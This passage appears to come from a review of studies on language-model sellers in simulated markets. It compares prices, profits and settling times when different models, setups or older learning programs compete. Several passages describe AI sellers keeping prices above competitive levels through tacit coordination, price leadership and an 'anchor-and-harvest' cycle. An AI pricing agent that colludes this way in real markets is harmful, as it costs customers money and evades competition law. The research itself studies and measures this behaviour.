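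Unlike profits, average prices were lower in all seven mixed markets than in the separate markets, though only by two cents for Gemini and Claude. The Gemini and Claude market earned more because its prices were more consistently close to the monopoly price of 2.05. Four of the 20 all-Gemini runs ended far above that price, where sellers earn little, compared with only one of the Gemini and Claude runs.

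Customers therefore did better in the mixed markets, although sellers' profits were about the same. Consumer surplus averaged 0.55 in the mixed markets and 0.17 in the single-model markets, on a scale where 0 is the surplus at the monopoly price and 1 is the surplus at the Nash price. Lee doesn't test this difference, and much of it comes from GPT-5-nano, whose sellers charged 2.62 on average when they competed only with each other. Among the markets without GPT-5-nano, the average price was 1.82 in mixed markets and 1.90 in single-model markets.

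GPT-5-nano also accounts for nearly all the markets that failed to settle. Only 11 of the 100 mixed runs that included it settled. Of the 60 mixed runs without it, 50 settled, almost the same as the 52 of 60 single-model runs. Lee describes this instability as contagious, with the other sellers responding to GPT-5-nano's small price changes. But a typical GPT-5-nano seller changed its price so often that its market would count as unsettled even if no other seller changed its price, so the count doesn't show how much the others were still adjusting theirs.

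### Who earns the most

In the markets with two models, profits followed a consistent order, with DeepSeek earning more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT-5-nano. The gap in the table is the difference between the two models' profit indices. Average prices are in brackets.

| Earned more | Earned less | Gap | Runs ahead, tied, behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (1.53) | Claude (1.59) | 0.12 | 10, 7, 3 |
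| Claude (2.07) | Gemini (2.09) | 0.07 | 6, 14, 0 |
| DeepSeek (1.79) | Gemini (1.85) | 0.28 | 14, 5, 1 |
| Gemini (2.05) | GPT-5-nano (2.07) | 0.35 | 15, 1, 4 |
| Claude (1.50) | GPT-5-nano (1.60) | 0.57 | 18, 1, 1 |
| DeepSeek (1.47) | GPT-5-nano (1.63) | 0.74 | 14, 1, 5 |

All six gaps are statistically significant on Lee's main test for them. Lee doesn't correct these p-values for multiple testing, but all six gaps would remain significant at the 5 per cent level after a Holm correction.

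In every pair, the model with the lower price earned more, as the demand formula predicts. In one market, two Gemini sellers charged 1.85 and two DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79. A price six cents lower brings in 27 per cent more customers and reduces the margin on each sale by 7 per cent. At exactly these prices, each DeepSeek seller would earn 18 per cent more than each Gemini seller, a gap of 0.25 on the profit index, compared with the observed gap of 0.28.

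Lee compares this to price leadership, an older theory in which one firm keeps the price high and others sell just below it. The leader loses customers to the followers, who benefit from the high price without supporting it. DeepSeek's results fit the follower's role well. Its profit index was 0.24 in markets with only DeepSeek sellers but 0.87 when it shared a market with Gemini, while Gemini's fell from 0.72 to 0.59.

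The formula explains why a price gap costs the higher-priced seller money, but not why that seller keeps its price high. A Gemini seller at 1.85 could increase its current profit by about half by cutting its price to 1.50, if the other three sellers kept theirs unchanged. Gemini sellers rarely cut their prices after the early periods, even when a rival undercut them, so the gap lasted. They may have been trying to keep prices high, or may only have stopped searching for a more profitable price.

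GPT-5-nano's losses have a different cause. Against Gemini, its average price was only two cents higher, far too little to explain a gap of 0.35. Lee attributes the gap to GPT-5-nano's slow adjustment towards its rivals' prices, which often left it above them just after a cut and below them just after a rise. In the market with all four models, it had the lowest average price, 1.36, and still earned the least. The order at the top also changed slightly in that market, with Claude at 0.16, DeepSeek at 0.12 and Gemini at 0.09.

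Lee points out that this would be difficult for competition law to deal with, because the firm that raised the price gained relatively little, while the firm that gained most followed the increase.

### Different patience, data and model size

Keppo and colleagues found that most differences between two sellers lowered prices. They used the standard duopoly and DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, with ten runs for each pairing:

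| Pairing | Average price | Price index | Average periods to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 1.80 | 0.73 | 195 |
| Patient seller and myopic seller | 1.62 | 0.32 | 141 |
| One seller can't see the rival's prices | 1.58 | 0.23 | 151 |
| 32-billion and 14-billion models | 1.78 | 0.67 | 458 |

Two identical patient sellers set prices 22 per cent above the Nash price. The markup fell to 10 per cent when the sellers differed in patience and to 7 per cent when they had unequal data. With models of different sizes it was 21 per cent, but prices took more than twice as long to settle.

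The difference in patience between sellers seems to have had little effect of its own, although Keppo and colleagues conclude that it disrupts coordination. Two myopic sellers charged 1.47, and the midpoint between their price and that of two patient sellers is 1.64. The mixed pair charged only two cents less than that midpoint. Making one seller myopic therefore removed about half of the price increase, and making the other myopic too removed the rest.

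In the run described in detail, the patient seller charged about 1.65 and the myopic one about 1.60. A better price would have raised the myopic seller's current profit by only about 1 per cent. By the demand formula, the myopic seller earned 29.8 per period and the patient seller 26.4. Both earned more than they would have under competition, and the patient seller again earned less than the myopic one.

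For unequal data, they offer a theoretical explanation. A seller who can't see its rival's prices may miss a price cut, so it can't reliably punish one. In their model, a seller keeps to the high price only if its discount factor is at least

$$\bar\delta=\frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{\pi^D-\pi^C+\rho\,(\pi^C-\pi^N)}$$

Here $\pi^D$ is its profit in the period when it cuts its price, $\pi^C$ its profit when both sellers keep the price high, and $\pi^N$ the Nash profit. $\rho$ is the probability that the rival notices the cut. With the standard duopoly's profits at the monopoly price, the threshold is 0.39 if the rival always notices and 0.56 if it notices half the time.

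The sellers in this experiment had a discount factor of 0.95, so by the formula a price cut would be profitable only if the rival noticed fewer than about one cut in 30. The seller with less data still saw its own sales, and demand had no random element, so a large cut by the rival would have caused an obvious drop in those sales. Missed price cuts are therefore unlikely to explain such a large fall in prices, unless the model failed to connect its sales with the rival's behaviour.

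That is roughly what happened in the run the paper describes. The seller with less data chose 1.60 and stayed there. The other tried 1.65, but its rival didn't follow, and it eventually settled at 1.55, close to its best response of 1.53. The experiment had no pair in which neither seller could see the other's prices, so it can't separate the effect of unequal data from the effect of having less data.

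Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as the leader and the smaller one as the follower in the pair with different model sizes. Their evidence is mainly the text the models wrote, in which the larger one often mentioned avoiding price wars. The prices support this description less well. In the run the paper shows, the larger model's price averaged 1.82 over the first 344 periods and the smaller one's averaged 1.89. Their prices ended at about 1.75 and 1.80, where the larger model earns 34.3 per period and the smaller one 30.0. The larger model charged less and earned more, the reverse of price leadership in Lee's markets.

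In five runs each of the patience and data experiments with GPT-5-mini, unlike sellers again charged less than two patient copies. The patient copies charged 2.31, far above the monopoly price of 1.92. The average price was 2.00 with unequal patience and 2.09 with unequal data, both still above the monopoly price. If both sellers charged 2.00, each would earn about 33, compared with about 24 at 2.31. A lower price would therefore have helped the sellers as well as their customers, much as in the mix of Gemini and Claude.

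The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Keppo and colleagues measure prices and compare each mixed pair with two patient sellers, who charged the most of any identical pair. Lee measures profits and compares each mixture with the average of its parts. Both studies found somewhat lower prices in mixed markets. Neither found strong evidence, when mixtures are compared with the average of their parts, that sellers compete harder simply because they differ.

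### Language models against older pricing programs

A Q-learning program differs from a language model more than two language models differ from each other. Keppo and colleagues first trained Q-learning programs against copies of themselves, then paired them with the patient DeepSeek seller. No pair settled within 1,000 periods. The lower of the two prices in the last period averaged 1.51 when the program had stopped learning and 1.58 when it was still learning. The average of both sellers' prices was therefore higher in each case.

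Bichler and colleagues found a similar pattern in the standard duopoly with a Fish-style Gemini 3 Flash seller. Its price index was 0.36 in three runs against Exp3, a program that learns only from its own profits, and 0.04 in five runs against a program that also uses the rival's prices to work out what every other price would have earned. The Gemini seller stayed near the monopoly price when it played against a copy of itself.

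In their market where the cheapest seller wins every customer, mixing different sellers had the opposite effect and raised the price. Two copies of their money-saving setup, in the version that consults Gemini every 25 periods, had competed the price down to 0.113, within the competitive range. Against four older learning programs, with ten runs each, the average market price was between 0.14 and 0.17. The Gemini seller took 71 to 72 per cent of the profit over the 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting programs that were still trying out higher prices.

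### When one seller holds the price up

Bichler and colleagues also paired two language models with different setups in this market, where the unit cost is 0.10 and no customer pays more than 0.36. One seller always had the Fish-style setup, with a full table of past prices. The other received a summary of past results and returned either a single price or a set of probabilities. Each row of the table reports the last 100 periods of a single 300-period run.

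| Model and rival's setup | Rival sees prices? | Market price | Fish-style seller's profit share | Rival's profit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, probabilities | Yes | 0.356 | 34% | 66% |
| Gemini, probabilities | No | 0.260 | 29% | 71% |
| Gemini, single price | Yes | 0.279 | 14% | 86% |
| Gemini, single price | No | 0.254 | 75% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra without reasoning, single price | Yes | 0.360 | 50% | 50% |
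| GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning, single price | Yes | 0.335 | 96% | 4% |

In all six runs, prices stayed far above the competitive range, which ends at 0.126. In the first run, the Fish-style seller charged the maximum of 0.36 in each of the last 100 periods. Its rival charged the same price in two thirds of those periods, and the two split the customers. In the other third, the rival charged one step less, about 0.347, and took the whole market. Together the two sellers earned 98 per cent of the monopoly profit.

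Under this arrangement, the Fish-style seller earned about 87 per period on average, compared with the 130 it would have earned if the two had always split the market at 0.36. The rival did not undercut in every period. It earned about 169, but could have earned 247 by always undercutting if the Fish-style seller had stayed at 0.36.

When the rival couldn't see prices, it could no longer set its own exactly one step below the other seller's. It learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable and raised its price too. The Fish-style seller repeatedly returned to a high price, lost its customers, and then briefly cut its price to win them back. Bichler and colleagues call this cycle "anchor-and-harvest". The average price was lower than in the first run, but the sellers still kept most of the possible profit.

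The seller with more information did not consistently earn more or less than its rival. Hiding prices from the single-price rival moved most of the profit to the Fish-style seller. In the same pairing, GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning divided the profit the opposite way from Gemini. Each combination ran only once, so another run could divide the profit differently.

Prices ended much lower in single runs with three sellers. When one or two Fish-style sellers competed with sellers that returned probabilities, the price fell to between 0.112 and 0.118, at or just above the top of the competitive range for three sellers. Markets with three Fish-style sellers had averaged 0.26.

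Bichler and colleagues also tested a more closely matched pair in the standard duopoly, where a seller with a slightly higher price keeps many of its customers. Both Gemini sellers had the same instructions and the full table of past prices, but one returned a single price and the other a set of probabilities. Over six runs, their price indices averaged 0.91 and 0.93, so neither seller consistently kept its price high while the other undercut it.
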